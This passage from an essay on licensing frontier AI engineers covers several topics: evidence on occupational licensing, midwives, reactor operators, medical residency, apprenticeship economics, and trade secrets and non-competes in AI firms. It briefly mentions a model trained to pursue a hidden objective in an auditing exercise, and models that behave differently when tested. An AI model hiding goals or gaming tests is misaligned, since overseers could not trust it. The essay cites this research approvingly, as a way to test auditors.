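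A homeowner can judge whether the tiles are straight, but not whether the wiring behind them will start a fire in ten years. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that ratings miss hidden dangers, harm to neighbours, and rare but severe mistakes. Their study is good evidence that stricter rules don't make customers happier, but much weaker evidence about whether they improve safety.

Most earlier research also found little or no gain in quality from stricter rules, including for electricians, building contractors and accountants. One study of new Air Force recruits found that those who grew up in the states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than the others, though basic dental work cost more in those states. A 2015 study of teachers did find some improvement, mostly in richer areas. But nearly all these studies compare strict rules with looser ones, because modern health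 services with no licensing at all are rare.

### Midwives

Early American midwifery is one of the few cases where researchers can see what happened when a completely open trade began to require a licence. In 1900 most women gave birth at home with either a doctor or a midwife in charge. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states started requiring midwives to have a licence. Anderson and colleagues compared deaths before and after a state changed its law with deaths in states that hadn't changed theirs at that time.

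One study found that licensing midwives cut deaths in pregnancy and childbirth by 7 to 8 percent, or around 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 births from an average of about 650. Midwives attended only about 40 percent of births before the First World War. If licensing didn't change that share and only their patients benefited, deaths among those patients fell by about 18 percent.

A state that licensed midwives might also have been improving hygiene in general, which would have saved mothers anyway. Anderson and colleagues therefore checked whether licensing reduced other deaths that better hygiene should have prevented, such as those from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to birth, and found no clear effect. Deaths of mothers also hadn't started falling faster in the years just before a law took effect. These checks make a coincidence less likely, though they can't rule out that some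 other local campaign saved the mothers.

A midwife's licence was often easy to get. Mississippi set no examination and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. In eight of the 18 states with figures from before and after the law, basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer was enough. Even the least demanding kind of law reduced deaths by about 5 percent. The reduction looked larger in states that required a diploma from a midwifery school, but the difference could be due to chance.

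Licensing midwives probably worked because officials knew what to teach. The biggest killer of mothers was childbed fever, an infection that midwives could help prevent by keeping clean and interfering less. Licensing also didn't noticeably reduce the number of women who called themselves midwives, although the census missed many untrained women who helped with a few births a year. Long training and a shortage of workers, two common worries about licensing, may have mattered little here.

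The doctors who pushed for these laws blamed midwives for childbed fever, and some wanted to abolish midwifery, even though contemporary studies found that mothers were more likely to die with a doctor than with a trained midwife. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had little political influence. A law can evidently save lives even when some of its supporters want to get rid of their competitors.

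In a more recent case, licensing widened the choice of midwives. Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states began to license midwives who weren't nurses, with little sign of any effect on the health of mothers or babies.

### Why states introduced licences

Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim (2005) studied the spread of American licensing in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, using records of 11 occupations. If professionals had wanted the laws mainly to keep rivals out, entry into each occupation should have fallen afterwards. Law and Kim thought the evidence better supported the idea that licensing spread because work had become too specialised for customers to judge.

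Anderson and colleagues also found that states with stricter rules for doctors had fewer deaths in childbirth, but they had figures for only two years, 1920 and 1930. They point out that something else that changed in that decade could explain the result. The midwife study, with 41 years of data, is much stronger.

A newer study, *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025, last revised June 2026), gives professionals a bigger role. It found that a state was significantly more likely to regulate an occupation once the occupation's members had set up a state association. An earlier version also found that licensing came sooner, and was more common, in jobs that could do customers more harm. Carollo and colleagues conclude that both public and private interests helped licensing spread, which seems right for the midwives too.

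Licensing rules also tend to outlast the reasons for them. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, a Cato Institute brief on the same research, reports that states rarely repeal them, even though technology and the work itself change. This is a particular problem for AI, where a list of licensed tasks could be out of date within a year or two.

### Guilds, modern licences and the AI proposals

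The AI proposals use features of modern licensing, but some of their likely effects are closer to those of a guild. The last column of the table covers Sharma's licence for engineers and ControlAI's licences for companies, neither of which is law.

| | Craft guilds | Modern American licensing | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | A charter from the town or ruler | Usually a state law, which a board carries out | A new federal law and a federal body |
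| Entry test | Apprenticeship, masterpiece and fees, often with rules on sex, religion and birth | Usually a course and an examination | Sharma: required courses and professional standards. ControlAI: a plan for managing risks |
| Length of instruction | Often three to five years, then travel; at least seven years in England on paper | From a short test to several years; about 1.4 years on average where states disagree | No agreed length for engineers; none for companies |
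| Control of prices and numbers | Caps on wages, apprentices and sometimes masters | Usually no direct control, but fewer people enter and prices rise | No price control or fixed quota; few companies could qualify anyway |
| Secrecy | Members often hid methods from outsiders and from each other | Schools teach most of the required knowledge openly | Companies already guard their methods, and security rules could require more secrecy |
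| Discipline | Inspections, fines and refusal of the guild's seal | Complaints to a board, which can fine members or withdraw a licence | Sharma: extra courses, fines or loss of licence. ControlAI: loss of licence, deletion of systems and prosecution |
| Portability | Mastership usually applied in one town | Often stops at the state border | A federal engineer's licence would be valid nationwide; a company's licence would stay with the company |

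The table suggests that the AI proposals could avoid one of the worst features of state licensing, which is that it discourages people from moving between states. In a brief on their research, Blair and Chung cite an estimate that state licences reduce such moves by 36 percent, while national licences have no such effect. A federal AI licence would let an engineer leave a bad employer in California for a better one in New York without getting a new licence.

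The proposals are closer to the guilds than to modern licensing on instruction and secrecy. A future nurse can usually choose among many schools, and a hospital that wants fewer nurses can't close those schools. Beginners in frontier AI depend on a few secretive companies for training, so a modest licence could restrict entry more than the same licence would in nursing.

The studies above found 17 to 29 percent fewer workers under licensing, even though modern boards, unlike guilds, generally don't set quotas. Those percentages don't apply directly to frontier AI, because the jobs pay so well that many people might accept an extra year of instruction, and companies might pay them during it.

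### Harm to people who aren't customers

These studies mostly measure whether customers got better service for their money. Supporters of AI licensing worry mainly about harm to people who aren't customers. If a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, most of the victims will never have used it. Its paying customers may have been happy with it, so the company could still score well in a study like Farronato's.

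Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that their calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. They estimate that, to reverse their result, the benefit to outsiders would have to be about 8.6 percent of the value of the work for each year of required training. That seems implausible to them for the jobs they studied. A bad barber can hurt a customer but is very unlikely to hurt anyone else. A benefit of that size is easy to imagine for frontier AI, if the licence does reduce the risk.

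Friedman's preference for certification also looks weaker here. A client can accept the risk of hiring an uncertified bookkeeper, but nobody can choose to be unaffected by an epidemic. Friedman himself gave the example of an incompetent doctor whose mistakes start an epidemic as a possible reason for licensing, though he still opposed medical licensing on balance.

In other dangerous trades, the law can make people pay for the damage they do. Kleiner and Soltas point to trucking, where companies must carry insurance or post a bond in case of a crash. This works because insurers can cover the cost of a crash. No company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make it careful enough, which is a good reason to have rules that apply before the harm happens.

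Whether a licence is worth its cost depends heavily on the size of the disasters it might prevent, as some invented figures show. Suppose frontier AI is worth $200 billion a year to its makers and users, and a licence destroys 12 percent of that, as in the ordinary jobs above, at a cost of $24 billion a year. If each disaster would cost $1 billion, the level at which Anthropic's draft bill begins to apply, the licence would have to prevent 24 a year to be worth it. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the licence would only have to cut the yearly chance of one by about a quarter of a percentage point.

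This is a strong argument for taking licences seriously, but it can be used to justify almost any rule, because if the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny claimed reduction in risk seems to outweigh any burden. So supporters still need a reason to think that a particular licence would reduce the risk, and the studies of home repairs and dental care can't provide one.

Experience may not soon show whether licensing AI companies prevents disasters. If ten companies each had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, we would expect two disasters over 20 years. A licence that halved the risk would reduce that to one, and nobody could tell from numbers that small whether it had worked. Researchers could instead count near misses, such as thefts of model weights or dangerous abilities that testers overlooked, but only if companies reported them honestly.

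Outsiders can also lose from a licence. If a frontier model helps scientists find a new drug, patients who never paid for the model may benefit. A licence that delayed the work would hurt them, and the standard studies leave out that loss as well. A shortage of engineers might also mean fewer people to test models and guard the weights. But people who want AI development to slow down may see having fewer engineers as a benefit. They and the economists could agree on every figure in this section and still disagree about whether a licence was a good idea.

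The midwife laws are the most encouraging example for supporters of licensing, since they saved lives and seem to have had few drawbacks. They addressed a danger that health officials understood, with simple rules that a nurse could teach. Frontier AI has a few rules of that kind, such as testing the version that will be released, but a law could require companies to run that test without limiting who may work there.

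## How people would qualify: apprenticeship, examinations and supervised practice

Sharma wants AI engineers to prove their competence before they enter the field. But what they would have to learn to work on frontier models, and who could teach it, is less clear than it was for midwives.

### What an examination could cover

Much of the theory is public. In a written exam, candidates could estimate the compute for a training run, explain how to divide a model among thousands of chips, or say why a model might behave differently when it detects a test. The exam could also cover security rules and the duty to report incidents. Universities teach most of this material, and examiners could mark the answers fairly.

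Practical judgement is harder to examine. During pretraining, engineers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, which should fall fairly steadily. If it jumps, the cause may be bad data, a faulty chip, or a setting that changes the weights too much at each step. Some jumps go away on their own, so engineers have to decide whether to wait, which may ruin the run, or go back to a checkpoint, which discards hours of work by thousands of chips.

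In 2022 Meta released the logbook of its OPT-175B training run, which engineers restarted by hand at least 35 times in about two months. Readers can see what the engineers tried, but they don't have to make the same decisions without knowing the results. The leading companies now publish much less about their training runs.

The examination would also have to vary by job. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities needs to know some biology or computer security, and may never work on pretraining.

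### How American reactor operators qualify

Nuclear plants have a comparable problem, since an operator must know reactor physics and also respond correctly to alarms. In the United States, *Operators' Licenses* (1987), a part of the Code of Federal Regulations that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces, requires a personal licence to work a power reactor's controls. A trainee may work them without one while a licensed operator directs and watches her.

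A would-be reactor operator first has to get a job at a nuclear plant. She takes the plant's course and makes at least five significant control changes that affect the reactor's power, either on the reactor or on a simulator that copies it. A doctor examines her. Her employer then asks the NRC in writing to test her, and certifies that she has finished the course and that the plant needs another operator.

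The written paper draws on 14 subjects, from reactor theory to emergency procedures. The paper for senior operators, who direct the others, draws on seven more. In the operating test, the candidate walks through the plant with an examiner and works in the simulator, where she reads the instruments, deals with alarms and cooperates with a control room team. A candidate who fails may apply again after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after any later one.

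Nuclear plants may write the tests themselves if the NRC approves them, and may mark the written paper. According to NRC (1998), the regulator's own staff conduct and mark the simulator test and the walk-through, which best show how someone performs.

The licence lasts six years at most. Operators take a practical test every year, have a medical examination every two years, and sit further written examinations. An operator who works too few shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before going back to the controls.

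A licensing scheme for frontier AI could copy much of this. Beginners could work under supervision without a licence, the regulator could mark the practical test, and a yearly retest would make sense because methods change fast.

An operator's licence covers only the plant named on it, and it ends when she leaves that employer. The NRC may excuse an experienced operator from the tests at a similar plant, but she still needs the new employer's support. This is sensible because plants differ. But Sharma intends AI engineers to keep their licences when they leave a bad employer, and the same rule would prevent that.

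### Medical residency

After medical school, American doctors spend three to seven years, depending on the speciality, as residents who treat patients under supervision. States generally require at least one year of residency and passes in a series of national examinations before a doctor can practise independently. Residents take on harder work as they improve. An outside body accredits the programmes and can withdraw its approval. A doctor who completes residency at one hospital can work at another.

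Residents also provide hospitals with cheap labour. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2017 draft) notes that residents typically work 80 hours a week, while fewer than a quarter of fully qualified doctors work more than 60. It cites a 1992 study in which surgical residents spent about 98 hours a week in hospital, around 20 of them on menial tasks.

An AI residency could give a beginner a few months each on data, pretraining, later training and safety tests. A supervisor could let her choose settings for small experiments first, and later put her in charge of a large run for a night. The accrediting body would have to check that the company wasn't just having her clean data for two years.

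### Smaller and simulated training runs

A reactor simulator has to match its plant closely, including its latest fuel load. Nobody can simulate a new frontier training run that closely, because part of the run's purpose is to find out how the model will behave.

An examiner could test candidates by replaying the records of a past training run. The candidate would see the loss, chip errors and test scores up to some moment, then decide whether to continue, go back to a checkpoint or stop. The examiner would know the outcome only of the choice the original engineers made. Companies own the best records, so a licensing law would probably have to make them hand some over.

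A small real training run would test more. Training a model with 9 billion parameters on 185 billion tokens takes about 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of ControlAI's threshold. At the H100 rental price and speed assumed earlier, it would cost about $14,000, and 64 chips would finish it in four and a half days. That is affordable for a professional examination, though too expensive for a student to practise often.

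A run on 64 chips would rarely produce the faults of a large cluster. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of its Llama 3 run on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, the candidate's run would have one every 33 days. The examiner would therefore have to introduce faults deliberately, perhaps by corrupting part of the data or slowing down a few chips.

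Safety testers could be asked to find a fault that the examiner has put in the model itself. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth failed; it could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data. A similar exercise would make a good practical test, although passing it wouldn't prove that someone could recognise a danger the examiners hadn't thought of.

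### Why an expert may teach slowly

To learn what these tests leave out, a beginner has to work with people who have managed large training runs. Like Epstein's guild masters, her employer risks losing an apprentice to a rival, and she may not have the money to buy the knowledge. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) shows that the employer can profit by teaching her gradually in exchange for her work.

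The simplest version assumes that the employer can teach instantly and at no cost, the engineer works unpaid, and she may leave at any time. Once she knows everything, she can produce output worth V a year for the rest of a very long career. Let v(t) be the yearly output she can produce after t years, r the interest rate, and T the length of the apprenticeship.

If she leaves at time t, she keeps an income of v(t) a year, which is worth v(t)/r. If she stays to the end, she will earn V a year from then on. That will be worth V/r when she finishes, but it is worth less now because she has to wait T − t years for it. She stays only if:

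V/r × e^(−r(T − t)) ≥ v(t)/r

The employer keeps what she produces during the apprenticeship, so it wants her to know as much as possible without leaving. It therefore teaches her until the two sides are equal:

v(t) = V × e^(−r(T − t))

Her output grows at the rate r and reaches V at the end. To find the employer's total gain, we discount the output at each moment back to the start, which means multiplying it by e^(−rt), and add it up:

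∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) × V × e^(−r(T − t)) dt = V × T × e^(−rT)

The t cancels out, so every year of the apprenticeship is worth the same amount to the employer, V × e^(−rT). A longer term gives the employer more of these years but makes each one worth less, because the engineer has to start with less knowledge. The total value to the employer is T × V × e^(−rT). Its derivative with respect to T is V × e^(−rT) × (1 − rT), which is zero when T = 1/r. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the best term for the employer is ten years.

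At the start, the engineer's output is V/e, about 37 percent of the full amount. The employer has to teach her enough to reach that output for free, since someone who knows nothing has no way to pay. Reaching it could take much more or much less than 37 percent of the employer's knowledge.

The table gives the results for an engineer who could eventually produce $1 million a year, with interest at 10 percent. Gains are present values at the start.

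| Term | Yearly output at the start | Employer's gain | Engineer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $819,000 | $1.6 million | $8.2 million | $9.8 million |
| 5 years | $607,000 | $3.0 million | $6.1 million | $9.1 million |
| 10 years | $368,000 | $3.7 million | $3.7 million | $7.4 million |
| 20 years | $135,000 | $2.7 million | $1.4 million | $4.1 million |

If the employer taught the apprentice everything on the first day, the total value would be $10 million, but she would receive all of it. The ten-year term reduces that total by $2.6 million because she spends years producing less than she could. If teaching her cost the employer $1.6 million, a two-year term would be enough to cover it.

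The ten-year figure isn't a forecast for frontier AI. Junior engineers in the field earn high salaries, which suggests that companies compete hard for them. *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, a 2013 working paper by Garicano and Rayo, finds that competition between experts can speed up teaching. But it also finds that an expert teaches more slowly if the novice may become a rival, which is a worry for AI companies.

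The real-world evidence in the working paper is mostly anecdotal. Management consultancies keep juniors moving between clients, so they don't become good enough with any one client to set up on their own, and young lawyers complain of years of drudgery. The model also fits poorly with the record of London's apprentices, because it predicts that they would stay, and about half left before their contracts ended.

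An employer can also collect more by overworking the apprentice. The published version of *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) adds hours and choice of task to the model. In the 2017 draft, overwork is worst at the beginning, when the employer has the most knowledge left to sell. The best term for the employer can still be 1/r if the extra hours go on menial work, but it is shorter if they go on skilled work, because extra hours of skilled work are more profitable when the apprentice knows more.

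### What a compulsory term would change

A legal maximum on the length of the apprenticeship would limit how slowly the employer could teach. In the table, cutting the term from ten years to five raises the engineer's starting output from $368,000 to $607,000 and costs the employer less than a fifth of its gain. Fudenberg and Rayo warn that the employer might respond by making her work even harder, and suggest that also limiting her hours could do more good.

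A licensing law would more likely set a minimum period of supervised practice, such as two years, before anyone may do the work alone. An engineer who left early couldn't use her skills, so her employer would no longer have to hold back knowledge to keep her. In the model, the employer teaches her everything at once and keeps her full output for two years, worth $1.8 million. She gains the other $8.2 million, so none of the $10 million is lost.

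The result is very different if the employer decides when she has qualified. If she could earn only $300,000 a year in another field, she would accept about 12 unpaid years to get the licence. The employer would gain $7 million and she would gain $3 million, the same as the other job offered. Fudenberg and Rayo similarly argue that a trainer who controls a certificate can make the apprentice keep working after she has learned everything, until the trainer has collected the certificate's full value.

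A law that sets a minimum apprenticeship should count the time automatically and let engineers take it with them to another employer. Otherwise, if the term were two years, a company could threaten to dismiss an apprentice in her twenty-third month for complaining about a skipped safety test. The law would also need to require a final examination, since working somewhere for two years doesn't prove that she was taught anything.

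In *General Training by Firms, Apprentice Contracts, and Public Policy*, Malcomson, Maw and McCormick (2002) argue for longer apprenticeships. In their model, companies teach too little because they pay for the teaching, while trained workers and their next employers get part of the benefit. A longer apprenticeship lets companies recover more of the cost, which gives them a reason to teach more. Fewer companies would then offer apprenticeships, so the paper also suggests a subsidy for each completed apprenticeship. But if the subsidy is too large, companies may take on "trainees" as cheap labour and teach them nothing.

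The disagreement is mostly about whether teaching is expensive. In frontier AI it may well be, because supervision takes the time of very highly paid people and a beginner's mistake could waste a lot of computing. That is a reason to allow a fairly long apprenticeship, but not to let the employer decide when it ends.

### When AI does the junior work

All these models assume that a beginner can do work useful enough to cover the cost of her training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of law firms, which bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If an AI system can review them for almost nothing, the associate has much less to offer the firm in return for her training.

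In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained worker with that of a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained worker produces more than e (about 2.7) times as much, apprenticeships remain at least as profitable as before AI. If the ratio is lower, the expert has less knowledge to sell, so the apprenticeship gets shorter and may disappear if AI improves further.

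The number e comes from the same calculation as before. The employer wants to start the engineer at V/e, or $368,000 in the example. Suppose AI makes anyone who produces less than $500,000 a year useless. She then has to start at $500,000, and her output doubles in only about seven years at 10 percent interest. If the limit rises to $900,000, the apprenticeship lasts about a year and brings the employer at most $950,000. An employer wouldn't take her on if teaching her cost more than that.

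AI may also make experts more productive. If a fully taught engineer could use it to produce $2 million a year, four times the $500,000 limit, the term would again be ten years. Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that the question is whether "the floor or the ceiling" is growing faster.

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) reports that companies have started to hire fewer juniors as AI takes over routine work, and warns that this will leave fewer experts later. Frontier AI companies could also hire fewer juniors, since models now write most of the code at Anthropic. If they did, beginners could struggle to get the supervised practice that a licensing law required.

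Rayo suggests that graduates could agree to work for lower pay after their apprenticeship, or governments could offer grants and loans. He prefers better university courses, which would bring students above the level of AI before they look for a job. For frontier AI, that would mean far more practical work on training runs than most courses can afford.

### Existing fellowships and certificates

Some AI companies already offer short periods of supervised work. OpenAI's residency has given people from other fields six months of paid work with its researchers. Anthropic's Fellows programme, announced in late 2024, pays people to do several months of safety research with mentors from the company. MATS, an independent programme that began in Berkeley, places participants with mentors from companies and research groups.

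Anthropic has said that most of its first fellows produced papers and that many later joined its staff. This suggests the programme is good at finding or developing researchers, but these results can't show which, because the company chose people who were already promising. Writing a good paper is also a different skill from deciding whether to stop a training run.

Neither of the main AI certificates requires a candidate to train a model or search one for dangerous abilities. The International Association of Privacy Professionals introduced a certificate in AI governance in 2024, with a multiple-choice examination on subjects such as AI law and risk management. In 2025 ISACA, an association of technology auditors, introduced one in AI audit for people who already hold an audit qualification.

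No published evidence seems to show that people with any of these credentials make fewer mistakes on frontier models than people without them. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving both groups the same faulty run, or the same model with a hidden objective, to examine.

### Who would offer the places

If the law required supervised practice on frontier models, the few companies that build them would control nearly all the places. If eight companies each accepted 25 beginners a year, only 200 people could begin supervised practice each year, even if 5,000 passed the written examination.

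The first supervisors would come from these companies too. They would not have completed the new apprenticeship themselves, so the licensing body would probably accept their experience instead, as Texas did with its software engineers.

A licensing body, rather than the companies, could choose the trainees. It could rank candidates by examination, or hold a lottery among those who passed, and require every licensed company to accept some of them. Companies would object to showing their methods to people they hadn't chosen, and a supervisor who didn't want a trainee could easily give her nothing useful to do.

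Public institutions could also offer places for trainees. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters that they had trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly two-thirds of ControlAI's threshold. The team also published its code and methods, so people outside the project could study the run.

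A 10²⁵ run for teaching would cost about $14 million in chip rental, or $280,000 each for 50 trainees. That is roughly the cost of an American medical degree, and it excludes pay for supervisors, whom universities would have to recruit from much better-paid jobs. A run at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ would cost ten times as much. It would take around four months on JUPITER, a European public supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 suitable chips, and other scientists couldn't use the machine during that time.

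Public funding can also limit how many people can train. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays for much of medical residency, but since 1997 Congress has largely capped the number of residents Medicare supports at each hospital. An AI scheme that depended on a yearly grant could face the same limit.

A sensible compromise would let trainees do most of their practice on public training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP and spend only the last few months at a company. More people could then qualify, and a company that refused a trainee a place would delay her by months rather than end her career. But people who support licensing mainly to limit how many can build frontier models would see this as a serious drawback, because each public run would teach another group how to build them.

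## Trade secrets and employers' control over who learns

A trainee who spends a few months at a frontier company will see methods the company wants to keep from its rivals. Many are trade secrets, meaning valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it secret. The company can use that protection and its employment contracts to limit what its engineers learn, whom they tell and what they use in their next job.

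### What a departing engineer may keep

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because other people don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. A patent expires after 20 years and requires the inventor to publish the invention, while a trade secret lasts until it gets out. But the protection is narrower than a patent's, because a rival who works out the same method independently has done nothing wrong. The law punishes people who get or use the secret improperly, for instance by copying files or breaking a promise of confidentiality.

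An employee who leaves a company is free to use her general skills anywhere, even if she learned all of them at the company's expense. For example, an engineer who moves from one frontier company to another can still use her ability to tell from experience whether a jump in the loss comes from bad data or a faulty chip.

Her old company's data mixture is different. The company tried 40 combinations of web pages, code, books and scientific papers on small models, at $50,000 each. For its $2 million, it got a list of half a dozen percentages, which is very probably a trade secret. She can remember the list without copying anything, and many American courts hold that a memorised trade secret is still a trade secret. But if her new colleagues ask whether they have enough code in their data and she says no, she may be using the list, or just the intuition any experienced engineer would have.

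Training methods cause similar trouble. A published paper often outlines a technique, but the company keeps secret the settings it has found that make the technique work in a large model. An employee's sense of which settings usually matter falls somewhere between public knowledge and trade secret.

Failed experiments are probably the hardest case. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, says that expensive research showing that a process does not work can qualify for protection. Suppose a researcher's old company spent $3 million learning that a promising design fails in large models, and her new employer proposes the same design. She can reveal the secret just by advising against it. If she says nothing, her new employer will waste $3 million, or possibly build something dangerous.

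### How know-how became company property

American employers didn't always have such a strong claim. In *Working Knowledge* (2009), the legal historian Catherine Fisk describes how early nineteenth-century courts treated a craftsman's know-how as part of the craftsman. An apprentice promised to keep his master's secrets, but the master promised to teach him the trade, and the apprentice could take what he had learned to another employer.

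An important change came in 1868 with *Peabody v. Norfolk*. Francis Peabody had a secret process for making cloth from jute, and his machinist, John Norfolk, had promised in writing not to reveal it. Norfolk left to help a rival. The highest court in Massachusetts treated the process as property and held that a judge could order Norfolk to keep his promise.

Norfolk had signed a promise of secrecy, but by the early twentieth century courts were willing to read a duty of secrecy into employment contracts that didn't mention one. Companies also increasingly claimed ownership of their employees' inventions. In 1892 a New York court stopped the chemist Henry Reichenbach from using Kodak's secret film formulas in a rival business, although he had done much of the work on the film. Fisk connects these changes to the rise of large companies that had research departments and saw knowledge as the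 firm's product.

Her history shows that over several decades, judges changed which knowledge counted as a worker's skill and which as an employer's property. Congress could change this again for licensed engineers.

### Google's files and xAI's engineers

Courts can draw the line much more easily when someone has copied files. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Ding, a Google software engineer, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files, which covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together.

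While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese start-up. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), a judge threw out the espionage counts on 20 August because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended at the time that he would benefit the Chinese government.

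The US Department of Justice said after the verdict that each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in total. He must also pay over $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) summarises their argument that Google had suffered no actual loss because Ding never used the files to build a product. A licensing body could bar someone who copies 1,000 files from working on frontier models without calculating the company's loss, whether or not his start-up succeeds.

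Ding was appealing by October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him that same month, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Elon Musk's xAI has had less success in court. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claims that Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of company shares, and then admitted in writing that he had taken secrets.

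On 2 September 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which barred Li from any generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. It also barred him from discussing generative AI with a competitor's staff. The order was due to expire on 7 October unless the court extended it, and was not a final finding that he had stolen anything. California bans non-compete agreements, which keep departing employees from working for rivals for a time, but this order had much the same effect while it lasted.

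xAI also sued OpenAI, in September 2025. Lin dismissed that case in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She found no claim of fact that OpenAI had encouraged them to steal secrets, or that they had used any there, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) reports.

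xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI had called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees. Even a lawsuit that fails may make other engineers nervous about leaving.

The amended complaint was mostly about a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it on 15 June 2026, and Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* reports that xAI cannot refile. Lin reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work and shouldn't risk a lawsuit each time, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*. OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never obtained any of xAI's secrets.

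If the case had continued, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls this one of the hardest questions in such cases. A finished model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can work out the exact data mixture from them. So the law is fairly good at catching engineers who copy files, but much less effective against those who only remember what they learned.

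### How employers keep knowledge in

Because companies can't easily police what engineers remember, they try to control what engineers learn. Some divide their staff into compartments. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access to the project. Compartments limit what any one person can take to a rival, but they also mean that a junior engineer may spend two years working on data without learning how the company does reinforcement learning.

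Companies also publish less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategically important. Students outside the companies therefore learn about new methods later, if at all.

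Nearly all these employers have staff sign a confidentiality agreement, which can cover more than trade secret law does. Some agreements also restrict criticism. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a clause in some British DeepMind contracts that forbids criticism of Google for life. On 30 October 2026 an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has removed the lifelong part for new hires but had not changed existing contracts.

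Non-compete agreements go further, because they keep an engineer from joining a competitor even if she has taken no trade secrets. California courts have refused to enforce most of them since 1872. DeepMind is based in London, where courts enforce reasonable ones. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, DeepMind has made some staff wait months before joining rivals and has kept some senior researchers on paid leave for a year. A former employee asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" These reports date from 2025, and there seems to be no public sign that Google has since dropped the terms.

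Paid leave protects trade secrets by keeping an engineer away from competitors until what she knows is out of date. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after a year of leave the best method she knew when she left will need about three times as much compute as the best one available. Her own skills also become dated during that time. Because the company keeps paying her salary, it has a reason to use paid leave only for people who know a lot.

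None of this has stopped senior people from leaving. Like the Venetian glassmakers, people with rare knowledge are hard to keep if someone else makes a better offer. Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic* reports that in 2026 Jumper left for Anthropic, Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and David Silver started his own company. Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back less than two years earlier.

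In April 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule banning nearly all non-competes, but a federal judge in Texas set it aside that August, two weeks before it was due to take effect. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and said it would challenge agreements case by case. State law therefore still mostly governs non-competes, so a frontier AI engineer in California is much freer to leave for a competitor than one in a state that enforces them.

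### What non-competes do to mobility

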